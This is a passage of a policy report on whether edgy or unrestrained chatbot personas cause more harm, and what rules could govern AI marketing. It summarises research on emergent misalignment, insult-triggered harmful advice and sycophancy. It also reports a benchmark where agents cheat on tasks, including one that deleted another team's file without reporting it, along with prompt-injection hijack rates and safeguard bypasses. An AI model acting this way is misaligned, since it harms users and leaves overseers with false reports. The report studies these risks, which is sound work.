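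ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Such mentions were therefore nearly 80 times as common per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. But a third of them came from outside the mode, and a feedback loop in training had spread the habit. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, "does not guarantee that learned behaviors stay neatly scoped". OpenAI shut off the personality in March.

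The goblin references that spread from an optional mode were harmless, and no one has shown that cruelty or recklessness would spread in the same way. Still, a company that rewards a model for being abusive in one mode has a reason to test its other modes too. A mode created only by changing the system prompt avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model.

The persona a model has during training may also affect which habits it picks up. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving one another advice. In 100 of them, a friendly helper responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who insulted it, and never did so with polite users. When the stories contained no sabotage, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

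In another experiment, helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. But when a system prompt told the model to be unhelpful and dismissive, it adopted more of the dismissive characters' habits.

This suggests that an edgy instruction such as "be dismissive" could have unintended effects by bringing out other things the model has learned about dismissive people. If the training text often shows rude people being cruel or reckless, a rude persona could pick up some of that. The experiment used crows so that the researchers could trace where a habit came from, so it shows how a persona can pick up a habit but doesn't demonstrate harm. It also shows that a friendly persona isn't automatically protected, because the helper in the sabotage stories was friendly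 throughout.

### Predicting how far a trait will spread

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much bad behavior would spread from one subject to another. They fine-tuned five models on examples of a single trait in a single subject, such as unsafe medical advice. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe advice, both on medicine and on a subject it had not trained on, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

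The two rates don't follow a straight line as percentages, but they nearly do after a probit transformation. This replaces each percentage with its position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The relationship is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate in the trained subject, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the rate in the new one and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the transformation. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the new rate rises along with the trained rate, and $\alpha$ sets the starting level. To take invented values, suppose that $\alpha$ is −0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 10% of the time would then give unsafe repair advice about 6% of the time. At 50% the prediction would be 21%, and at 90%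 it would be 49%.

When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to all five models, it accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs of subjects they highlight. On the harder test of predicting a model left out of the fit, the line typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a much flatter slope than the others when the researchers trained the models on extreme sports and tested them on medicine. The method is therefore useful for estimating how far unsafe behavior will spread in a new model, but a developer would still have to test it.

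Most of the usual training settings didn't change how much a behavior spread to other subjects relative to how well the model learned it. A developer could reduce the spread by training more gently, but the model would then also learn less of the intended behavior. Training only the last three layers did reduce the relative spread. From medical advice to repairs, the slope of spread against intended behavior was 0.37 when the researchers trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three. This didn't work for sycophancy, which spread to new subjects almost one for one whatever the researchers did. Training a companion app's character to flatter users about one thing may well make it flatter them about everything.

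None of this lets a regulator predict danger from an edgy persona. The formula starts from a measured rate of unsafe or sycophantic answers and predicts more of the same trait elsewhere, so an inspector who knows only that a chatbot is foul-mouthed can't use it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before any narrow training, could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. That could help a developer decide where to look for problems, but it too concerns models that someone then trains on bad examples.

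### Training for warmth

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). PCWorld's *Oxford study* (2026) reports that the team used Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, and analyzed more than 400,000 responses.

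*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) created its training data by having a model rewrite ordinary answers in a warmer style. The instructions required the model to preserve all the facts and core content, keep additions short and avoid emojis, so the training examples were supposed to differ from the originals only in style.

Models trained to sound warm were up to 30% less accurate than the originals and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs (summarized in Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). They still refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the problem. The team also trained some models to sound cold, to check whether any retraining of style would cause errors, and these were about as accurate as the originals.

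A change of manner can therefore make a model less reliable even when its training data contain no false information. In this case the model was made kinder, so a regulator who pushed companies towards gentler personas could reduce the number of people chatbots insult but also cause them to mislead more people.

Warmth in this experiment also involved more than tone. The rewriting instructions called for validating the user's feelings and offering reassurance, and a model that learns to validate feelings may also validate beliefs. Similarly, instructing a model with an edgy persona not to worry about offending people could change what it asserts, whereas instructing it to swear more changes its vocabulary.

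### Training a model to swear

Few controlled tests look at crude language alone. The clearest is in a blog post by the blogger megasilverfist, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. An AI model rewrote ordinary factual answers about random Wikipedia topics with frequent swearing, and two models then rejected any rewrite that changed the facts or turned hostile towards the reader, leaving about 2,000 answers. The blogger fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the profane answers and another on the clean versions, then asked both models the open-ended questions from the original study of emergent misalignment.

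The profane model's behavior changed a great deal. It insulted a user who said they were bored, and when offered one wish, it once asked for an unredacted FBI file on the rock band The Doors. An AI judge gave both answers the worst possible score, although neither would do much damage. The judge marked profane answers down even though the blogger had told it that swearing didn't count as misalignment.

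The blogger then read the 75 answers with the worst scores and found 10 that were clearly malicious and two that were merely selfish. The model trained on clean answers produced no malicious ones. The blogger concluded that nearly everything the profane model wrote, including the harmful answers, was consistent with "someone who swears a lot", and that the harmful answers sounded more like an unpleasant person than a cartoon villain. In a later note, megasilverfist reported that the internal change in the profane model also differed from the change in other misaligned models.

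This careful amateur experiment suggests that training a model to write crudely can also produce a little real malice, but it doesn't support much more than that. The ten malicious answers came from the worst 75, so they don't give a rate for the model as a whole. One person did most of the judging and could see which answers contained swearing. The model was small, and the training had also made it less coherent. The test didn't include requests for help with crimes, so it doesn't show whether a profane model would refuse them less often.

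Swearing might not be the cause of the misalignment. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports some misalignment, on the first attempt, from training on harmless answers that kept mentioning excrement. Those answers differ from normal ones in content as well as tone, but it's hard to call them evil. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites several other cases in which harmless or unrelated training data caused misalignment. Perhaps almost any strange training slightly disturbs a model's normal character. A fair test of profanity would therefore also need a model trained on an equally odd but inoffensive style, such as talking like a pirate.

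An AI company or a university could run that test without much difficulty. It would train copies of one large model, each on a polite, profane or pirate version of the same answers, keeping every refusal in place. It would then send every copy harmful requests, factual questions and messages from users in distress. Another model would rewrite the responses in neutral language before they were judged, so that the judge couldn't penalize the swearing. If the profane copy still did worse than the pirate copy, regulators would have a reason to treat crude language as a safety problem in its own right.

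## Whether products sold as less restrained cause more incidents

Chatbots differ in their training, filters and users as well as their personas. The simplest way to compare them is to send them all the same requests and count the harmful answers. Several groups have done this since 2025, and some included a product sold as less restrained or as emotionally close.

### The same requests to rival chatbots

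Grok came last in a test of how chatbots handle hate. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that the requests resembled those of ordinary users, from survey questions to document summaries, and that both people and AI graded the answers. Anthropic's Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100. Grok scored 21, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*.

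The test began a few weeks after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. xAI had already withdrawn the few lines of instructions it blamed for the posts, so the low score suggests that Grok's problem went beyond those instructions.

But the ADL scored how well a model detects and counters hateful ideas, so a model could lose points for summarizing an extremist document without objecting to it. A chatbot sold on not lecturing people will tend to do badly on that measure. One of the ADL's three categories also covers anti-Zionist claims, and people disagree about which of those are bigotry and which are politics. Part of the gap between Grok and Claude may therefore exist because Grok lectures users less, as xAI advertises.

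In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested how ten popular chatbots, not including Grok, responded to requests for help with violence. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys asked for help with attacks in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity, an AI search engine, helped every time, and Meta AI helped 97% of the time. Neither company sells its chatbot as daring. Claude did best, discouraging the user in 76% of responses and often adding details of a crisis helpline, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

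Character.AI failed in another way, by encouraging violence in seven cases, and the CCDH called it "uniquely unsafe". Any chatbot with weak filters can hand over information, but one that plays a character may also go along with a user's plan in order to stay in the role. Seven cases are too few to establish this explanation, but it is consistent with the experiments in which assigned personas weakened refusals.

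The most informative comparison may be between ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI, which Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls a ChatGPT "wrapper", meaning it runs on OpenAI's technology. My AI refused most of the requests, while ChatGPT was among the eight chatbots willing to help. The two may have used different versions of the model, but Snap's safeguards and instructions probably explain some of the difference.

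Harmful answers can also become more or less common between one company's releases. In a CCDH test, described in slides on the EU website Better Internet for Kids (2026), researchers asked two OpenAI models about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 included harmful content in 53% of its answers, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 with a new approach it called "safe completions", so its public statements would have led readers to expect the opposite result.

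In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each produced a feasible plan for a serious attack in under 12 hours. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) adds that the investigators had to bypass safeguards to get these plans. Outsiders can't rank the platforms, because GAO identified them only by letter in its results and tested each on one of two scenarios. If skilled testers can bypass the safeguards of four platforms with such different reputations, looser restraint probably matters most for people who ask plainly and would give up after a refusal.

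### Companion apps in long conversations

Testing a companion app with a single request reveals little, because its users may talk to it for months. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika and Character.AI with nine simulated users. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. The ninth was an "incel", a member of an online community of men who resent women for rejecting them.

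The study, from Seattle University, ran in stages:

1. An AI model wrote a description of each user, and a clinical psychologist reviewed it.
2. Another model played the user in a paid Replika account set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. It began with 40 exchanges about everyday life, because companion apps often behave differently with someone they have just met.
3. The simulated user then raised risky subjects, with up to 15 turns for each scenario. There were 25 scenarios in all.
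4. GPT-5 classified every reply as harmful or harmless.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the procedure on Character.AI. They found that 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies were harmful, compared with 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586.

Very little of the harm came from hostility. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, and only 1.4% refused or set a limit. When a simulated user said they intended to do something risky, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. In one exchange, a user with an eating disorder planned to go a day without food, and Replika offered to help them stick to the plan. However, Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario with the most obvious danger, active suicidal thoughts.

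These results fit the Oxford experiment in which models trained to sound warm became more likely to validate false beliefs, but they offer little support for the idea that a daring brand predicts harm. Replika's developer had sold erotic role-play and Character.AI had filtered explicit material, yet Character.AI's rate of harmful replies was more than twice Replika's. Sexual openness did seem to matter in a scenario about risky sexual role-play, where 48.6% of Replika's replies were harmful.

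The percentages are uncertain. GPT-5's judgments of harm matched a human's for 86.8% of a sample of 250 exchanges, but if about 15% of that sample was harmful, a judge that called every reply harmless would have matched the human's judgments about 85% of the time. Still, the gap between the two apps is large, and errors in judging would explain it only if they affected one app much more than the other.

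Juneja and Lomidze didn't test an ordinary chatbot, so their study can't show whether companions are more dangerous than ChatGPT would be with the same users. The two categories also overlap. Torney told a US Senate hearing that general chatbots count as companions when people use them for emotional support (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens also showed that a cautious brand doesn't guarantee safety.

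### How often AI agents cheat

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes Grok and many of its rivals. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work.

An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan tested each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeated each variant five times, and averaged the cheating rates across the scenarios.

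The table combines figures from the tracker, Faisal, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
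| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok, the model with the edgiest branding, finished second to last out of 20, but this single result is weak evidence that branding predicts conduct. If the order were random, any given model would have a one in ten chance of finishing in the last two places.

The Google models are stronger evidence against that claim. Google markets Gemini conventionally, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok and almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A regulator who judged the two Gemini models by their marketing would have treated them alike.

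The exact order matters less than the size of the gaps. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Gray Swan's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates near 50% usually have wider intervals, so chance could explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok 4.7. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between either of them and Gemini 4 Neon.

Grok 4.7 is also an imperfect test of whether products marketed as edgy cause more incidents. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertises it for coding and office work, promises "our best-calibrated safeguards to date", and doesn't mention rebellion or spice. The tracker's tasks were ordinary jobs, so Gray Swan presumably tested the model without its "Unhinged" mode. The announcement also mentions a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. Such training rewards results, which can teach a model to fake them. That could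 explain the score even if the persona had no effect, although rivals use this kind of training too.

The ranking changes for other hazards. Gray Swan also tests whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. InternetUA reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. The chance was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which isn't known for an edgy persona. The companies' advertising gave no indication of either result.

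Cheating is a different harm from abusive or sexual output, since an agent that deletes another team's file hasn't humiliated anyone or encouraged a person in crisis. The two might still be connected. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that small cheats are a warning about situations where more is at stake. Faisal cites Anthropic research, published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Neither shows that a model's cheating rate predicts how it treats its users.

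Cheating rates also depend on who measures them. Britain's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to count how often models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute's figures are minimums. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and says every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least sometimes.

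Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can at least check for favoritism.

### Why incident databases can't settle the question

Tests like these show how a product responds to a researcher's prompts. Incident databases record harm to real people, which is what regulators want to prevent, but a raw count of incidents is very weak evidence of which product is more dangerous.

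The main gap in the evidence is that incident counts don't account for usage. Juneja and Lomidze report about 542,000 monthly users for Replika and 20 million for Character.AI. If the two apps harmed users at the same rate, Character.AI would still produce about 37 times as many incidents. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes wrongful-death suits against both OpenAI and Character.AI. These suits show that the worst outcomes aren't limited to companion apps, but a widely used chatbot would face more suits than a small one even if it were somewhat safer.

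Press attention distorts the counts too. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news coverage and uses AI to generate summaries and labels. It recorded the ADL's study of six models under the title *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), although the ADL had found gaps in all six. Another entry, *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'*, concerns a feature that OpenAI never released. The monitor labels it a hazard, not an incident, but anyone tallying all entries would still count it against ChatGPT. A company that courts attention with a daring brand will collect more entries than a less publicized rival whose product behaves just as badly.

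Collecting complaints from users avoids relying on the press but creates other distortions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 accounts of misbehaving agents and describes them as "Reports, not verified events". An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as causing no real damage and 3.4% as severe. The reports come from sites programmers use, such as GitHub and Hacker News, so the collection probably overrepresents coding tools. It also can't show how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble.

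Most of the evidence on products sold as less restrained comes from one company, xAI. Even with perfect records of fifty more Grok incidents, researchers couldn't separate the effect of Grok's persona from the effects of xAI's small safety team or Grok's link to X. They would need to compare several companies with similar safeguards and different branding.

Users also choose products for their reputation, so two chatbots that behave identically can have very different incident records. Incidents can even be attributed to the wrong brand. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a service that offers criminals AI with "no filters, no guardrails" and runs on Grok with its safeguards bypassed. A crime by one of the service's customers could count against Grok even if that customer never saw Grok's marketing.

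### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would compare the number of incidents per million conversations before and after a company changed a product's persona, while it kept the safeguards fixed. Leaving aside harm that a chatbot starts unprompted, that number depends on two things:

$$R = h \times f$$

Here $R$ is the number of incidents per million conversations, $h$ is the number of conversations per million in which someone asks for something harmful, and $f$ is the share of those in which the product provides it.

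Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of every million conversations involve a harmful request and the product complies with 5% of them, causing 100 incidents. The company then introduces and advertises a brash persona. Harmful requests rise to 3,000 per million and the compliance rate rises to 6%, so there are now 180 incidents per million. Of the 80 additional incidents, the change in the model's behavior alone accounts for 20, the change in users alone for 50, and the combination of the two for the other 10.

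Tests like the ADL's, which send every product the same requests, measure only $f$, so they would miss most of the increase. Incident databases don't separate $h$ from $f$, because they combine both with the total number of conversations in one figure. Separating them matters because a rule on the persona would mainly lower $f$, whereas a rule on advertising could lower $h$.

A before-and-after comparison could mislead if something else changed in the same week, such as a news story that sent curious teenagers to the product. The company could avoid this by giving the new persona to a random half of its users without announcing it. Both halves would have the same kinds of people, so a difference in their incident rates would come from the persona. The company could measure the effect of marketing separately by keeping the persona the same everywhere and advertising it in only some regions.

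The testers would also have to define an incident in advance and look for incidents in a random sample of conversations. If they relied on complaints, a burst of press coverage could raise the count without any change in behavior. They would need to record which mode each user had chosen, a detail that NHTSA left out of its questions to Tesla.

Detecting a difference in rare harms requires a lot of data. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the test would need about 4.3 million conversations with each persona to detect a rise from 100 incidents per million to 120. For a severe harm that occurs once per million conversations, detecting the same 20% increase would take about 430 million conversations per persona, and detecting a doubling would take about 24 million. The largest chatbot companies could run tests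 of any of these sizes, but the maker of a small companion app could study only the more common harms.

If xAI's account of the "MechaHitler" posts is right, the company nearly ran such a test by accident, because Grok's instructions changed while the model stayed the same. Grok's replies on X were public, so xAI could have compared the number of antisemitic posts per million replies before, during and after the change. This would still have tested only one set of instructions on one platform. Luka's removal of erotic role-play from Replika in 2023 is less useful, because it changed the companions' character and their permitted content at the same time.

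For most products, only the company has the records needed to measure how often incidents occur. Many of the conversations are intimate, and users would reasonably object to outsiders reading them. But a company could run an automated classifier over its own logs, let an auditor check a small sample with the names removed, and publish only the number of conversations and incidents for each persona.

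## Which rules on positioning could apply to AI products

Companies rarely publish incident counts by persona, so lawmakers have to choose rules without knowing how much harm a crude persona or a daring advertisement adds. The precedents suggest seven candidates:

- A boast ban would forbid advertisements that present missing safeguards as an attraction, much as British alcohol codes forbid selling a drink on its strength.
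- An evidence rule would let a seller call its product "less restricted" only if it published test results behind the claim.
- A purpose rule would treat marketing as evidence of what a product is for, as the EU ban on undressing systems does.
- An age limit would keep minors out of a looser mode, as Texas keeps them off pornographic websites.
- A safety floor would list safeguards that no mode may switch off. The recall of Tesla's rolling stop had a similar effect on "Assertive" mode.
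- Inducement liability would make a seller pay for an unlawful use that it promoted, as in the file-sharing cases.
- A launch assessment would require a company to study the risks of a looser mode before releasing it, as the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms.

The table gives short answers to four questions about each rule. The free-speech answers apply to the United States, where the constitutional limits are strictest.

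| Rule | Does it reach the harm? | Would it survive a free-speech challenge? | Can a seller escape it by staying silent? | Does it punish honest disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast ban | Indirectly at best | Probably not, if the advertisement is true | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence rule | Indirectly, by informing buyers | Probably, if it covers only facts | Yes | A little |
| Purpose rule | Only if the marketing points to a harmful use | Probably | Mostly | Rarely |
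| Age limit | Only harm to minors | Often for sexual material, less clearly for anything else | No | No |
| Safety floor | Yes, for the harms it lists | Probably, if the list is narrow | No | No |
| Inducement liability | Only for a use the seller promoted | Probably | Mostly | Rarely |
| Launch assessment | Yes, if the company must fix what it finds | Unsettled | No | Somewhat |

### Banning the boast

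A ban on advertising looser restraint can reduce harm only by attracting fewer risky users or by giving companies less reason to loosen their products. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either. The bans on "light" cigarettes also suggest that existing users would easily find the product under a new name.

A ban on accurate advertising of a chatbot would probably fail the *Central Hudson* test because the state could regulate the chatbot itself instead. The ban on stating the strength of beer failed the same test.

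The ban most restricts sellers who are candid. The statement "This mode refuses less than our standard one" is useful to a parent setting up a family computer, but it also advertises missing safeguards. A seller could comply by deleting it, which would leave the parent less informed.

Britain could adopt such a rule more easily, though it would still affect only the advertisement. The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explains that the regulator can judge only how a seller presents an AI assistant, not what the assistant does. The ASA expects evidence for objective claims but tolerates obvious exaggeration, so a seller would probably have to prove "no filters" but not "unhinged". It has already ruled against advertisements for apps in which users create AI characters for sexually suggestive chats, because the advertisements objectified women.

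### What others have proposed about AI marketing

Most proposals and lawsuits about AI marketing concern claims that a product is safer or more competent than it is, not claims that it is less restrained. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), model legislation drafted for three consumer, privacy and children's groups, would ban any wording in a chatbot's advertising, interface or answers that implies its output is equivalent to a licensed professional's. It would not stop a seller from calling a chatbot "unfiltered". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that Texas has investigated Character.AI and other companies on the similar theory that they misleadingly suggest they offer legitimate mental health care.

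In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that the states' theory concerns what OpenAI said about the model, not whether the model is dangerous. The theory is sound consumer law, but it has the awkward side effect of giving buyers much more to sue over when a company promises safety and falls short than when it promises few limits.

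Even critics of AI regulation, such as Sayyed (2026) in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, accept that US deception law covers express, falsifiable claims about what an AI product does. The Federal Trade Commission has used that law against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", and Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of its AI-writing detector. The claim "no filters" is also falsifiable, because a product either has filters or doesn't.

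On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed going much further, with a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the agency quotes AI companies' marketing as evidence that they promised the best answer they could give. On this theory, a company that steers its model away from such answers without telling users may be deceiving them. According to the draft text quoted in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), a company may avoid the problem by stating openly that its model has other aims. The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version.

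Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) note in their joint objection that the draft's footnotes quote xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". If the FTC treats "unfiltered" as a promise, a company could break it by adding safeguards. An open refusal would be unlikely to deceive anyone, but a company that quietly softened answers in its "unfiltered" mode might have to justify the change to the agency. The three groups argue that the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it, and that the FTC has no authority to make a company rebuild its product to match its advertising. This distinction matters for safety because a company that has exaggerated how unfiltered its product is should be able to correct its advertising without removing safeguards.

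Industry groups prefer to regulate themselves. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends encouraging best practices and opposes restrictions on content. An American self-regulation body already has an AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative, led by Protzmann, who wrote *AI Chatbot Companions*. A self-regulatory code could ban sellers from boasting that their products are less restrained, though the sellers who profit from such boasts would have the least reason to sign it.

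State officials may not need a new law to act. EPIC, one of the groups behind the model bill, and three former federal officials wrote a guide to the powers states can already use against companies that offer dangerous chatbots to minors. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI to serve as a template for other plaintiffs and give lawmakers ideas about what to prohibit.

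### Publishing test results behind the claim

Advertisers already need evidence for objective claims, and an evidence rule would require them to publish it. For a "less restricted" chatbot, the useful figures are the share of harmless requests it refuses and the share of seriously harmful requests it fulfills. If the chatbot refuses fewer harmless requests than before and doesn't fulfill more harmful ones, the seller has removed needless caution. A single refusal score, like the one Nous Research published for Hermes 4, can't show this because it doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones.

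The seller would also have an incentive to choose a flattering test. Refusal rates depend heavily on how a test is framed, so the regulator would have to specify the test in some detail. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF consider today's benchmarks too unreliable for a general disclosure law. But they think benchmarks can support claims that companies choose to make, which is how an evidence rule would use them.

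A law that makes a company publish something compels speech, and the company can challenge it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards a court might apply:

1. Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. The law has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
2. The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech and is easier to pass.
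3. The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 Supreme Court case, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. Most laws survive it.

xAI is already testing which standard applies to AI. It sued to block a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, but applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer* and warned that xAI might still win in the end. The case is on appeal at the Ninth Circuit.

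An evidence rule should be easier to defend than AB 2013 because it would apply only to a seller that had made the claim in its advertising. It would help prevent buyers from being misled, the purpose for which the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer*. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A count of answers to a fixed set of requests would fit that advice. A "harmfulness rating" or a required warning would be riskier. Bilyk (2026), in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, reports a lawsuit against the warnings that California wants on social media.

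Publishing reports creates a risk for honest companies. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that plaintiffs and regulators can compare every required report with what a company tells its customers and investors. A seller can avoid both the report and the comparison by never calling its product "less restricted" and letting its reputation spread by word of mouth.

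Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring every chatbot company to make disclosures, whatever it advertises. The model bill would require monthly safety information. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring companies to disclose their system prompts, which might be easier to defend because the text already exists and the company doesn't have to give an opinion. They cite a study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. Disclosing system prompts would let outsiders see an instruction to be politically incorrect, but not a trained persona or a weak filter.

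### Treating marketing as proof

Purpose rules and inducement liability use advertising as evidence without banning it, so they raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban on boasting about looser restraint. A purpose rule can also determine how heavily a product is regulated. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) gives an example from European health care, where a chatbot that qualifies as a medical device of class IIa or higher also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. A general wellbeing chatbot usually faces much lighter requirements.

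Neither rule does much about looser restraint in general, because "unfiltered" describes how a product behaves rather than what it is for, and because a seller can usually avoid both rules by keeping its advertising vague.

The model bill would close that gap by making a chatbot company liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. Marketing and intent would no longer matter. But a company liable for every injury would have a strong reason to refuse any doubtful request. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects to a New York bill on similar grounds, arguing that liability for "harmful" replies would let the government punish true statements whenever it could point to a supposed injury. The model bill also covers only injuries to users, so it wouldn't help a woman whose photograph a stranger had altered.

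### Age limits

Age limits protect minors from a looser mode but do nothing for adults who come to depend on a chatbot or for people whose pictures its users upload. They are easiest to defend for sexual material, since the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law in 2025. Courts have begun to allow limits beyond sexual material too. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision Techdirt, a technology news site, blamed on moral panic.

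A crude chatbot that avoids sexual content is a harder case. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and swearing is milder than most of what those games contained. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that banning AI companions for minors would fail strict scrutiny too. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* questions whether the First Amendment protects such conversations at all, and asks who the speaker is. Until a higher court rules on this, a legislature can't safely assume that either view is correct.

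Proposals also differ in how many people would have to prove their age. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan US Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would require chatbots to verify users' ages, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery*. It would also make it a crime to knowingly offer minors a companion that solicits sexual content from them or encourages suicide or violence. ITIF opposes checking everyone's age and prefers a "child flag", a signal to apps that a user is a child. A flag would spare most adults from showing a document, but it would protect only children whose parents set it.

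### Safeguards that stay on in every mode

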